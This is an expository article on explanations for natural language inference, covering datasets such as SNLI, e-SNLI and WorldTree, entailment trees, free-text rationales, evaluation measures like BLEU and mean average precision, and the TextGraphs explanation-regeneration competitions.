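# Entailment trees and explanation graphs for natural language inference

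## Natural language inference and the forms an explanation can take

Natural language inference is a task in which a person or computer program decides whether one short text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. The premise is assumed to be true. The answer is one of three labels: *entailment* if the premise supports the hypothesis, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if it does neither. Researchers originally called the task recognizing textual entailment. In *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, Abzianidze (2023) credits the change of name mainly to two influential works, from 2009 and 2015.

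In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 labelled sentence pairs. The standard hand-labelled collections at the time held fewer than a thousand examples each. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked them to write one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

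Two captions of a single photograph describe the same scene, which removes most of the doubt about whether they refer to the same event. Bowman and colleagues illustrate this doubt with two reports of a sinking boat, one placing it in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The reports contradict each other if they concern the same sinking and are neutral if they don't, but their wording doesn't show which is the case. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced a second large dataset, MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English.

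### What counts as entailment

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis when no possible situation makes the premise true and the hypothesis false. Natural language inference uses a looser test. SNLI workers were told to rely on the caption and their knowledge of the world, and a common definition requires only a conclusion that "a person would typically infer". For example, in SNLI the premise "Man chopping wood with an axe" is labeled as entailing the hypothesis "The man is outside". A man can chop wood indoors, but most people picture it outdoors, and *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) lists this label among those that rest on stereotyped scenes.

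A definition based on typical readers' judgments produces labels that can vary from reader to reader. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each of about 57,000 of the pairs. At least three of the five labels matched for 98% of these pairs, and all five matched for 58%. Agreement was weakest on neutral pairs, roughly as one would expect if people draw the line between "follows" and "might be true" in different places.

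A science exam question can become a hypothesis for natural language inference when it is combined with its answer. The question alone cannot be a hypothesis because it asserts nothing. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) uses grade-school multiple-choice questions such as "Why do astronauts need oxygen in the backpacks of their spacesuits?", with the answer "to help astronauts breathe in outer space". Together, these become the statement "Astronauts need oxygen in their backpacks to help them breathe in outer space". If the question also describes a situation, that description can serve as the premise, as in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024). Often there is no situation, so the premise is empty and the hypothesis must be supported by general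 knowledge alone.

That makes exam questions good material for the study of explanation. The survey *Reasoning with Natural Language Explanations* (Valentino and Freitas, 2024) separates problems whose explanation a reader can extract from the text from problems that need definitions or abstract relations from elsewhere. Most exam questions are of the second kind. Caption pairs often are too, but the knowledge they need is so ordinary that readers supply it without noticing.

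### Why researchers wanted more than a label

A correct label doesn't show how a program reached it, and a program can often predict the label without seeing the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the correct label for 67% of the SNLI test pairs, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 52 to 54%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

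The cause was the way people write captions to order. Workers who need an entailed caption quickly tend to generalise, so a dog becomes an animal and a beach becomes "outdoors". For a contradiction, it is easy to add "nobody" or say that everyone is asleep. The words "outdoors" and "outside" were among the five strongest signs of entailment in SNLI, probably in part because the instructions used the caption about animals outdoors as their example of entailment. Gururangan and colleagues then retested three strong models on only the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The best model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 72.7%. This is still about twice as high as random guessing, so the models had learned something besides the giveaways, though less than their original scores suggested.

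Replacing the crowd workers with language models did not remove the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models the SNLI instructions. A classifier that saw only the resulting hypotheses labelled 86 to 96% of them correctly, compared with 72% for the human-written ones. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) tests a training method meant to counter the bias by giving less weight to pairs with strong giveaways, and finds that accuracy on SNLI is 0.20 percentage points lower without it. This figure is hard to interpret because a test set with the same giveaways is a poor measure of whether a model has stopped using them.

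Correct explanations appeared harder than labels to produce from the hypothesis alone. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added a crowd-written explanation to every SNLI pair, then repeated the hypothesis-only experiment with explanations in place of labels. On the first 100 test pairs, a network that saw only the hypothesis got 66 labels right, while a network given the same input wrote about 7 correct explanations. The sample is small and the networks were modest even for 2018, so the tenfold gap may not hold for other samples or models. But the direction makes sense, because most good explanations mention something in the premise, which these networks never saw.

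### One pair explained in three ways

The following pair comes from e-SNLI.

- Premise: A man and a woman sit on a park bench with a set of newlyweds behind them.
- Hypothesis: People are outside.

The label is entailment, and hardly anyone would dispute it. There are at least three ways of writing down why.

One way to explain an inference is to highlight words. A reader might mark "man", "woman" and "park bench" in the premise, and "people" and "outside" in the hypothesis. The highlights show which words are relevant but not how they relate, so Abzianidze holds that they are only part of an explanation. His example is a premise about drugs that slow down or halt Alzheimer's disease and a hypothesis that people treat the disease with drugs. Highlighting every relevant word there would still leave out the fact that slowing a disease is a way of treating it.

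An explanation can also be a free-text rationale, a sentence of prose such as "A man and a woman are people, and a park bench is in a park, which is outside." Human annotators tend to be briefer. In a similar example from the copy of e-SNLI on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, the premise describes people jumping over a mountain crevasse and the hypothesis is "People are jumping outside." One worker's whole explanation is "The mountain is outside." Any reader can fill in the missing steps, but a program that checks the explanation must first work out what they are.

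The third way is an entailment tree, which puts every fact on its own line and also states what follows from each combination. Here, the hypothesis is at the top, and each statement follows from the two indented beneath it.

```
People are outside.                              [hypothesis]
├── A man and a woman are people.                [fact]
└── A man and a woman are outside.               [intermediate conclusion]
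    ├── A park is an outdoor place.              [fact]
    └── A man and a woman are in a park.         [intermediate conclusion]
        ├── A man and a woman sit on a park bench.   [premise]
        └── A park bench stands in a park.           [fact]
```

The three lines marked as facts appear in neither the premise nor the hypothesis, and the inference fails if any one of them is missing. The tree has three steps, each an inference from two or more statements to a conclusion. Two of the steps end in an intermediate conclusion, a new sentence that somebody had to write. Other trees would also be valid. The newlyweds are also people, and if they are behind a park bench they are presumably in the park, so a second tree could reach the same hypothesis without mentioning the man and woman.

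Chains and graphs are looser structures, and the same facts can illustrate them. In a chain, each fact shares something with the next. For example, the premise mentions a park bench, a park bench stands in a park, a park is outdoors, and the hypothesis mentions being outside. The fact that a man and a woman are people doesn't fit in this chain because it links the premise to the hypothesis by a separate path, sharing "man" and "woman" with the premise and "people" with the hypothesis. Adding it turns the chain into an explanation graph, which is a set of facts (the nodes) with links between them (the edges). An explanation graph shows which facts belong together, but not necessarily the order in which to combine them or what follows from combining any two. An entailment tree is a graph that shows both. Its leaves are known statements, its root is the hypothesis, and every node in between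 is a statement that its children jointly entail.

### The general scheme

All of these structures aim at the same thing, and a line of notation is enough to state it. Call the premise *p*, the hypothesis *h*, and let the explanation *E* be a set of facts *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₙ. Quan and colleagues define *E* as logically valid if and only if

*p* ∪ *E* ⊨ *h*

that is, if the premise and the facts, taken together, entail the hypothesis. The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment in the strict, logical sense. The label on the pair needed only the loose sense, and the explanation fills the space between the two. From the park bench alone it does not strictly follow that anyone is outside. Once the three facts are on the table, it does. For an exam question with no premise the scheme shrinks to *E* ⊨ *h*.

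A contradiction can be explained in the same way, except that the premise and facts must entail that *h* is false. Abzianidze points out that neutral pairs have no proof comparable to those for the other two labels. To explain why a hypothesis doesn't follow, one describes a situation in which the premise holds and the hypothesis doesn't. This is one reason entailment trees deal with entailment, while free-text rationales exist for all three labels.

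The scheme also allows trivial explanations. If *E* contains only the statement "If a man and a woman sit on a park bench, people are outside", the hypothesis follows at once, but nobody would learn anything from the explanation. Explanations should therefore meet other requirements besides logical validity, such as a rule that each step should make only one small inference.

### Truth, validity, completeness and faithfulness

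Explanations can fail in largely unrelated ways, and much of the confusion in this field comes from treating evidence about one kind of failure as evidence about another.

A hypothesis can follow from false facts. If "Every bench is outdoors" replaced the two facts about parks, the hypothesis would still follow, in fewer steps, but the new statement is false because waiting rooms have benches. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem in formal proofs, where an overgeneral statement such as "all animals are mammals" may still prove a theorem.

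A step is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. Suppose the tree had "A park is a public place" instead of "A park is an outdoor place". Every line would be true, but the step to "outside" would be invalid, since some public places, such as libraries, are indoors. Making a premise more accurate can also weaken a step. Some parks have a roof, so "a park is an outdoor place" is strictly false as a statement about all parks. Another worker who explained the crevasse pair wrote that a crevasse is "usually" outside, which is true, but then the conclusion follows only typically, not strictly. Many everyday generalisations have exceptions like these, so anyone who uses them as premises has to either overstate the fact or weaken the step.

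An explanation is complete when nothing is missing from it. For the park-bench pair, Quan and colleagues (2025) used the single sentence "A man and woman are at the park" as the explanation, and a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, could not derive "outside" from it. Under the scheme above, an incomplete explanation is invalid, but the distinction is still useful because an incomplete explanation needs another fact, whereas a bad step must be removed. Completeness also depends on the reader. An adult already knows that parks are outdoors and that men and women are people, but a prover needs such facts stated explicitly. Quan and colleagues describe human annotators' explanations as often incomplete, but they may be incomplete only for a prover.

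A reader can check all of this from the explanation alone. That isn't true of faithfulness, which is how well the explanation reflects the process by which a model reached its answer. The park-bench hypothesis contains the word "outside", one of the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI, so a classifier could label the pair correctly without reading about the bench. A language model could then print the tree shown above. Its facts would all be acceptable, its steps would hold and nothing would be missing, but it would have played no part in the answer.

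## Free-text rationales and what they leave out

Researchers who study free-text rationales for natural language inference often use e-SNLI, which adds written explanations to the SNLI pairs. Camburu and colleagues, who created it, chose ordinary prose over a formal notation because end users can read it and crowd workers can write it without learning anything new. The explanations were easy to collect, but judging them proved difficult.

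### How crowd workers wrote e-SNLI

The 6,325 workers saw a premise, a hypothesis and the label, and had to explain why the label was right. They first highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation that used at least half of them. In one pair, the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" contradicts the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick". The worker explained, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Camburu and colleagues collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair.

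The instructions required an explanation of entailment to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise did not already contain, whereas a neutral or contradictory pair needed only one reason. This difference is fair because a single conflict is enough for a contradiction, while entailment requires support for the whole hypothesis. It also made entailment the hardest label to explain. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations by hand, with partial credit for partial answers, and found an error rate of 9.6% overall and nearly 20% for entailment. Workers often justified only one part of the hypothesis, or repeated the hypothesis when the premise almost contained it.

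Some workers filled in a template, such as "Just because [whole premise] doesn't mean [whole hypothesis]." A program found these templates in 11% of cases, and workers wrote new explanations for them.

Even with these faults, free text has advantages that have been hard to achieve with structured explanations. According to Abzianidze, a trained annotator needs about 20 minutes to build one entailment tree, and the main collection has at most 2,000 trees. Free text also covers all three labels. For example, one neutral pair has a premise about a woman standing behind a child in a swing and a hypothesis that mentions a mother and her daughter. One worker explained the label by writing, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

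### Why highlighted words don't explain a label

The highlights in e-SNLI are a second set of explanations. A program can easily score them by counting the words that two sets of highlights share, but two people can highlight the same words for different reasons. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and treated highlights as one of three main kinds, alongside free text and structured explanations.

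*LiTEx* (2025) describes two e-SNLI workers who both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that one does not wear a tank top in Alaska. Each reason depends on a fact about clothes or weather that the highlights don't contain. Other workers highlighted different words but gave essentially the same explanation. In the same data, explanations that relied on world knowledge came with short highlights, probably because the knowledge was not in the text.

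### The first models and their scores

Camburu and colleagues trained one neural network to choose a label and then explain it. Its label accuracy was 84.0%, the same as a network trained without explanations. However, when they read its output for the first 100 test pairs, only 35% of the explanations for correctly labeled pairs were correct.

The second design reversed the order. One network wrote an explanation, and another chose the label from the explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to about 82%, but the better of two versions wrote correct explanations 64% of the time. The design works because human explanations usually reveal the label. A network given only the human-written explanations chose the right label for 96.8% of the test pairs. Phrases such as "does not imply" probably indicate the neutral label regardless of the words around them. A program can therefore recover the label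 from an explanation that gives no good reason for it.

Reading explanations by hand is slow, so Camburu and colleagues also tried BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many words and short phrases a text shares with reference texts. For each pair, they used two of the human explanations as references and scored the third against them. The human explanations scored 22.5 out of 100. The first network scored almost the same, 22.4, even though about two thirds of its explanations were wrong. The better network of the second design scored 27.6, well above the human explanations, even though about a third of its explanations were wrong.

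Two good explanations may have no words in common. Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* In the premise, a man plays the accordion while happy people pass by. In the hypothesis, he performs a mime act while angry people glare at him. One model generated the explanation "Happy people are not angry people." Another generated that the man cannot play the accordion and perform a mime act at the same time. Both explain the contradiction, but they would have no overlap under BLEU. An explanation can also copy nearly all of a reference and still be wrong. Camburu and colleagues mention a 20-word explanation that was incorrect because of a single word.

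Abzianidze argues that someone explaining a premise and hypothesis has a wide choice of what to say, unlike a translator, whose source text determines the content. Explanations of the same pair can differ considerably in length. In the e-SNLI development set, the longest explanation for each pair averages 18.3 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and the shortest averages 9.1.

Researchers using e-SNLI therefore typically drew 50 to 100 pairs at random and compared the generated explanations with the human ones by hand. Abzianidze objects that this is slow, unrepresentative and hard to replicate. It is also imprecise. If 64 of 100 explanations are correct, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so a sample of this size can miss quite large differences between models.

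Larger rating studies also found that automatic scores matched human ratings poorly. Schuff and colleagues collected 500 ratings for each of seven models, whose BLEU scores ranged from 19 to 29. The model with the highest BLEU score was not rated significantly better than the one with the lowest, and the human-written explanations ranked in the lower half. The raters were crowd workers, and the researchers discarded 31% of the responses as too fast to be careful, so noise in the ratings may have hidden real differences. In *e-ViL* (2021), which covers 3,566 rated explanations for tasks that combine images and text, the best automatic score had a correlation of only 0.29 with the human ratings.

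The problem has become more obvious as models have improved. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) had four language models explain 840 e-SNLI pairs. The explanations had BLEU scores between 3 and 5 on the same 100-point scale. Differences in the set-up rule out an exact comparison with 2018, but these scores clearly do not mean that GPT-4o mini explains captions several times worse than the first e-SNLI network did.

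### Different reasons for the same label

People's explanations differ in their reasons as well as their wording, and both kinds of variation make BLEU unreliable. *LiTEx* sorts explanations into eight categories. Six rely on the text itself, such as a synonym or a detail missing from the premise, and two rely on world knowledge. A trained annotator categorized the three explanations for each of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs. For 61% of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one category, even though they all explained the same label. This share was highest for entailment pairs, at 78%, compared with 48% for neutral pairs.

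The e-SNLI workers explained labels that somebody else had chosen. In two later datasets, LiveNLI and VariErr, the same person chose the label and explained it. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the explanations in both datasets into the eight kinds and found that annotators favour different ones. One LiveNLI worker appealed to social norms or typical causes in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%. Hong and Chen's team also found annotators giving the same reason for different labels, the opposite of the e-SNLI pattern. Two people might both object that the premise doesn't mention something, but one would choose "neutral" and the other "contradiction". They disagree about where to draw the line between labels, which readers couldn't tell from the labels alone.

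Annotators' habits are hard to see in any one explanation. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of four VariErr annotators had written a response. It was right 57% of the time when given a single label and explanation, and 96% of the time when given the average of 50 responses by one person. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The responses included labels, so some of this accuracy reflects annotators' preferences for particular labels. Even so, the result suggests that a score based on one reference explanation partly measures similarity to its writer's habits.

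An annotator can keep the same label but change the reason for it. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked five annotators to judge each of 225 SNLI hypotheses twice, first against the caption and later against the original photograph. They then compared the two explanations for the 170 hypotheses on which the pattern of disagreement had shifted, which gave 850 pairs. In 414 pairs both the label and the reason changed, and in 234 neither did. In another 157 the annotator kept the label but changed the reason, which the labels alone would not show. That is 40% of the pairs where the label stayed the same and the reasons were clear enough to compare. These changes don't mean the annotators were inconsistent, because a photograph shows things that its caption leaves out.

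### Explanations written by language models

Language models made free-text explanations even easier to produce. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 some crowd-written example explanations and had it explain 250 SNLI pairs, with the correct label supplied. Raters preferred the e-SNLI explanation for 64% of pairs and GPT-3's for 25%. When the researchers wrote the prompt examples themselves, those figures changed to 50% and 41%.

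Readers can prefer a free-text rationale even when it omits a step in the inference. In one example, the premise describes a man with a watch and an oven mitt who is about to cook some meat, and the hypothesis is that a man is cooking something to eat. GPT-3 wrote "Cooking is usually done to prepare food to eat." The e-SNLI worker wrote that meat is a food and added a remark about oven mitts and hot utensils. Two of three raters preferred GPT-3's version, although it never states that meat is food and "usually" leaves room for exceptions. The worker's version supplies the fact about meat but doesn't mark the oven mitt as a side remark, so a program would have to guess what a reader can tell at once.

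Dhaini and colleagues tested whether explanations help a classifier choose the label. They trained four small classifiers on e-SNLI pairs with and without an explanation attached. GPT-4o mini's explanations raised average accuracy by 17 to 19 percentage points, and human-written ones raised it by 29. However, the prompts told the language models not to hint at the label, while the e-SNLI workers had no such rule. Since a classifier can predict the label from the explanation alone for nearly all human explanations, at least part of their advantage may come from giving away the answer.

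### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This reasoning is also a free-text explanation, usually longer than an annotator's and written by the same model that chooses the label. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) reports an early test on 250 e-SNLI pairs, comparing prompts that asked for the label only, for an explanation and then the label, or for the label and then an explanation. The figures are percentages of correct labels, averaged over several sets of prompt examples.

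| Model | Label only | Explanation, then label | Label, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 44.0 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

Writing the explanation before the label made three of the four models worse, InstructGPT by 15 points, and helped only the newest model. Ye and Durrett also read the explanations that InstructGPT wrote after choosing a label. They judged that 98.8% of these explanations supported the chosen label, though only 62.0% of the labels were correct.

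The accuracy figures are out of date, because developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven such models on SNLI pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Every model improved, with accuracy ranging from 55 to 77% before reasoning and from 75 to 78% afterwards. On MultiNLI, however, five of the seven got worse. Models trained to reason first may also do unusually badly when made to answer at once, which would exaggerate the gain on SNLI. Nor does a gain in accuracy show whether the written chain reflects how the model reached its answer.

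A chain of thought supports one label, but models can generate explanations for the others just as readily. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) prompted four models for every distinct explanation of each possible label on the 500 VariErr pairs, with the option to give none when a label had no reasonable justification. Three of the models explained all three labels for practically every pair, and the fourth explained an average of 2.87. Human annotators had explained an average of 1.76. A fluent explanation from one of these models is therefore weak evidence that the label is right, since the model could nearly always explain a rival label too.

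This doesn't matter much for some uses. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to estimate how 100 people would divide between the three labels. The estimates were about as good with generated explanations as with human ones, but much worse without human labels. They were scored by their distance from the real division, with zero for a perfect match. The distance was 0.265 for GPT-4o on its own, and 0.187 when it was given four human labels with the annotators' explanations. It was 0.192 with the same labels and explanations written by GPT-4o, and 0.252 with one generated explanation for each label and no human labels.

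When nobody has supplied labels, researchers need some way to separate good explanations from merely fluent ones. Zuo and colleagues had the models grade their own explanations from 0 to 1. The larger Llama model graded more strictly when it saw all its explanations for a pair together, giving an average of 0.65, than when it saw them one at a time, which gave an average of 0.85. For most of the models, discarding the low-scoring explanations brought the spread of labels closer to that of 100 crowd workers. But each model was grading its own explanations in these cases, so a mistake it makes consistently could appear in an explanation and be missed in the grading.

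## WorldTree: facts linked by shared words

Explanations are easier to compare when they draw on the same stock of sentences. Two explanations that use the same fact then word it identically, so a program can match that fact exactly. In *WorldTree*, Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) built such a stock for the science exams that American children take in third to fifth grade (about ages eight to eleven). They began with 2,201 multiple-choice questions and explained 1,680 of them. Most of the others needed something the format handled poorly, such as spatial or mathematical knowledge.

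### Tables that read as sentences

WorldTree stores its facts in 62 tables, with 4,950 rows in total. Each table covers one kind of relation, such as what kind of thing something is, what it is made of, or what causes what. A table of changes, for example, has separate columns for the process, the starting state and the end state. Extra columns hold the connecting words, so each row reads as a sentence, such as "Boiling means changing from a liquid into a gas by adding heat energy." A program can therefore use each row as structured data or as ordinary text.

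An explanation lists 6.3 facts on average, each stored as a row. Two sentences are linked automatically if they share a word, and the annotation rules require every fact to share a word with the question, the answer or another fact in the explanation. The annotation tool displayed these links as coloured lines while the annotator worked, so unconnected terms were easy to spot. Jansen and colleagues call the result an explanation graph.

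### Four roles in one explanation

Each fact also has a label for its role in the explanation. One exam question asks, "Which occurs as the kinetic energy of water molecules increases?" The correct answer is that liquid water becomes water vapor, and the explanation includes these facts:

| Role | Fact |
|---|---|
| Central | As a molecule's kinetic energy increases, temperature will increase. |
| Central | Boiling means changing from a liquid into a gas by adding heat energy. |
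| Grounding | Water is a kind of liquid. |
| Grounding | Above 100 °C, water is a gas called water vapor. |
| Lexical glue | Temperature is a measure of heat energy. |
| Lexical glue | To add means to increase. |
| Background | Matter is made of molecules. |

Central facts state the science that the question tests. The two here apply to any substance, so neither mentions water. Grounding facts connect the central facts to the things in the question, linking "liquid" to water and "gas" to water vapor.

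The two central facts still use different words, since one ends with a rise in temperature and the other requires someone to add heat energy. The two lexical glue facts connect them by relating temperature to heat energy and "add" to "increase". Most adults wouldn't need either glue fact, and Jansen and colleagues describe lexical glue as an artificial category that exists because facts have to share words. The background fact is true and on topic, but the inference works without it.

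*Ranking Facts for Explaining Answers to Elementary Science Questions* (D'Souza, Mulang' and Auer, 2021) reports that the average explanation in the corpus's development set has 3.05 central facts, 1.76 grounding facts and 1.32 lexical glue facts. About one fact in five therefore only connects wording, so an explanation with six facts usually contains fewer than six pieces of science.

### How much to spell out

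One question is what would best help a tree survive a forest fire, and the answer is thick bark. A science teacher may only need to be told that bark is a protective covering. A fourth-grade student might also need to be told that thicker objects resist damage better. A five-year-old might need to be told that fire harms trees and that protecting something means preventing harm. An explanation from first principles would add that protecting a living thing helps it survive.

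Jansen and colleagues aimed between the last two levels, because a program has even less experience of the world than a small child. They stopped short of first principles because writing out so much implicit knowledge was laborious. The explanation for thick bark still has 13 facts in the version printed in Jansen and Ustalov (2020), *TextGraphs 2020 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration*. The longest explanation in the corpus has 21 facts and explains why a pot of boiling water held less afterwards. It includes the facts that a burner is part of a stove and that being on something means touching it.

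Annotators needed about 60 hours of training. After that, most explanations took 5 to 10 minutes to write and about 5 more to review. Annotators checked each of their own explanations twice, then made corrections listed by a second annotator. There is no figure for agreement between annotators, since two people can write different correct explanations. To keep the corpus consistent, the tool showed annotators earlier explanations of similar questions, which they could draw on. This probably worked, but it also made the explanations less independent of one another.

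### How often facts recur

The 3,686 rows in use appear in an average of 2.9 explanations each. The most common, "an animal is a kind of organism", appears in 89. Only 1,535 rows appear in more than one explanation, and the other 58% appear in just one.

Jansen and colleagues wanted to know whether a program could explain a new question by adapting the explanation of an old one. They drew random samples of questions and measured the proportion that shared facts with at least one other question in the sample. This proportion rose with the logarithm of the sample size, so each further gain requires several times as many explanations. They then estimated the corpus size needed to cover 80% of questions.

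| Facts the method needs in common with a known explanation | Explanations needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 500 |
| 2 | about 2,500 |
| 3 or more | at least 20,000 |

The last figure is an extrapolation to more than ten times the size of the corpus. The first probably overstates how useful one shared fact is, because two questions can both rely on "an animal is a kind of organism" and otherwise have nothing in common.

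*WorldTree V2* (Xie, Thiem and colleagues, 2020) extended the corpus to 5,114 questions and 9,216 facts in 66 tables, with about 1,000 more hours of annotation. Most of the new questions came from middle-school exams, for students up to about age 14. V2 also dropped the background role.

The larger corpus raised the estimate of how many facts the exams require. In 2018, Jansen and colleagues predicted that the number would level off at around 6,000. V2 already uses 7,737, and Xie and colleagues put the total between 14,000 and 25,000. Some of the difference comes from the harder questions, but the difference also suggests caution about the other forecasts from the first corpus.

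V2 also includes 344 inference patterns, which are templates for explanations of a common topic. Each pattern has slots for facts, along with conditions on which facts can go together. In the pattern for changes of state, one slot takes a fact about a process and another takes a fact about the substance before the change. "Melting means changing from a solid to a liquid" fits with a fact about ice, because ice is solid. A fact about freezing doesn't fit with one about steam, because freezing starts from a liquid. These conditions are stricter than just requiring a shared word, because the word also has to appear in the right column of each table.

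### Recurring facts and theories of explanation

The facts that recur most are mainly general. In *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, Valentino and Freitas (2022) counted how often each central fact appeared in WorldTree. The most common, a fact about boiling and evaporation, appeared 33 times, and in 20 explanations it was linked to the fact that water is a liquid at room temperature. They also found that the most reused central facts tended to share the fewest words with the questions they explained. For example, a statement about "substances" can explain questions about puddles, kettles and wet laundry without mentioning any of them.

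Valentino and Freitas connect this to unification, a theory in the philosophy of science which holds that explaining an event means showing that it fits a pattern covering many other events. The theory is partly a response to a problem with treating explanation as deduction. We can use the laws of light and geometry to deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height and the sun's position, and this explains the shadow's length. We can just as validly deduce the flagpole's height from its shadow, but this doesn't explain the height. A set of facts can therefore entail a hypothesis without explaining it. Valentino and Freitas conclude that researchers shouldn't judge explanations by entailment alone.

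The flagpole example is a good reason to accept that conclusion, but the evidence from WorldTree is weaker. Valentino and Freitas hold that patterns of unification emerged in the corpus without anyone intending them. But the annotators had instructions to reuse facts where possible, and a tool that offered them facts from earlier explanations. This must be part of why the explanations concentrate on a few general facts.

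### Recovering an explanation by ranking facts

By 2019, a language model could answer about 90% of the elementary exam questions without giving any explanation, as Jansen and Ustalov (2019) note in *TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration*. To address this, they organised a competition in explanation regeneration. A system receives a question, its correct answer and the whole store of facts, and must rank all the facts by how likely they are to be in the annotator's explanation. *Hybrid Autoregressive Inference for Scalable Multi-hop Explanation Regeneration* (2021) describes this as abduction, which means reasoning from a statement to the facts that would best explain it.

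The usual score is mean average precision. Suppose the reference explanation has *n* facts, and the system places them at ranks *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ, counted from the top. The average precision for the question is

AP = (1/*n*) × (1/*r*₁ + 2/*r*₂ + … + *n*/*r*ₙ)

Each fraction is the proportion of facts down to that point in the list that are correct. A perfect system puts the *n* correct facts in the first *n* places and scores 1. Mean average precision is the average of this score over all questions.

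Xie and colleagues give an example about a meteor that heats up as it compresses the air in front of it. The reference explanation has five facts, which a simple word-matching program placed at ranks 1, 7, 137, 215 and 8,650. Its score was

AP = (1/1 + 2/7 + 3/137 + 4/215 + 5/8650) / 5 ≈ 0.27

Nearly all of this score comes from the first two facts. If the program had found the last fact at rank 500 instead of 8,650, its score would have risen by only 0.002. A system can therefore score fairly well by finding the obvious facts and still miss one that the explanation depends on.

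The competition ran at TextGraphs, a workshop on graph-based methods for language processing. Thayaparan, Valentino and colleagues (2021) describe the third round in *TextGraphs 2021 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration*. Each year, the baseline program matched words and gave rare words more weight.

| Year | Corpus | Measure | Baseline | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
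| 2019 | WorldTree | Mean average precision | 0.296 | 0.563 |
| 2020 | WorldTree V2 | Mean average precision | 0.234 | 0.603 |
| 2021 | WorldTree V2 with relevance ratings | NDCG | 0.501 | 0.820 |

The jump in 2021 reflects a change of measure. As with free-text rationales, a single reference explanation can't cover every good answer. In 2019, Jansen and Ustalov checked the top-ranked facts for 14 questions by hand. They judged that 12 to 27% of these facts, depending on the system and the length of the list, were highly relevant but missing from the reference. For a question about how being green helps a grass snake, the fact that camouflage is an adaptation for hiding counted as an error because the annotator had used a different fact about camouflage.

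The 2021 round therefore used about 250,000 ratings from annotators, who had graded 30 facts per question from 0 to 6. NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) gives more credit for facts with higher ratings and for placing them nearer the top. This is fairer to systems that find a good alternative, but it measures relevance, not completeness. For a question about why the Sun appears to cross the sky, several top-rated facts state in different ways that the Earth's rotation causes the apparent motion. A system could rank all of them first, even though those after the first add little to the explanation. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021) addresses the same problem using expert ratings.

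### Where the scores came from

Much of the task was searching for similar text. The 2020 winner, from Baidu, used a language model to rank the facts and then re-rank the most promising ones, and scored 0.59 on the development questions. Adding a component for combining information across linked facts raised the score by only about 0.01, and averaging several copies of the system added another 0.02. D'Souza and colleagues used a much older learning method with hand-designed features instead of a large neural ranker. They scored 0.507 on the 2019 test questions, higher than most of the systems in that year's competition.

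Facts that share no words with the question or answer better test whether a program can combine facts. Jansen and Ustalov (2019) give a question about why recycling newspapers is good for the environment, with the answer that it helps conserve resources. The explanation needs the fact that trees are a source of paper, which shares no important words with the question or answer. A program that follows shared words can reach this fact only through others, such as "A newspaper is made of paper" and "Trees are a kind of resource."

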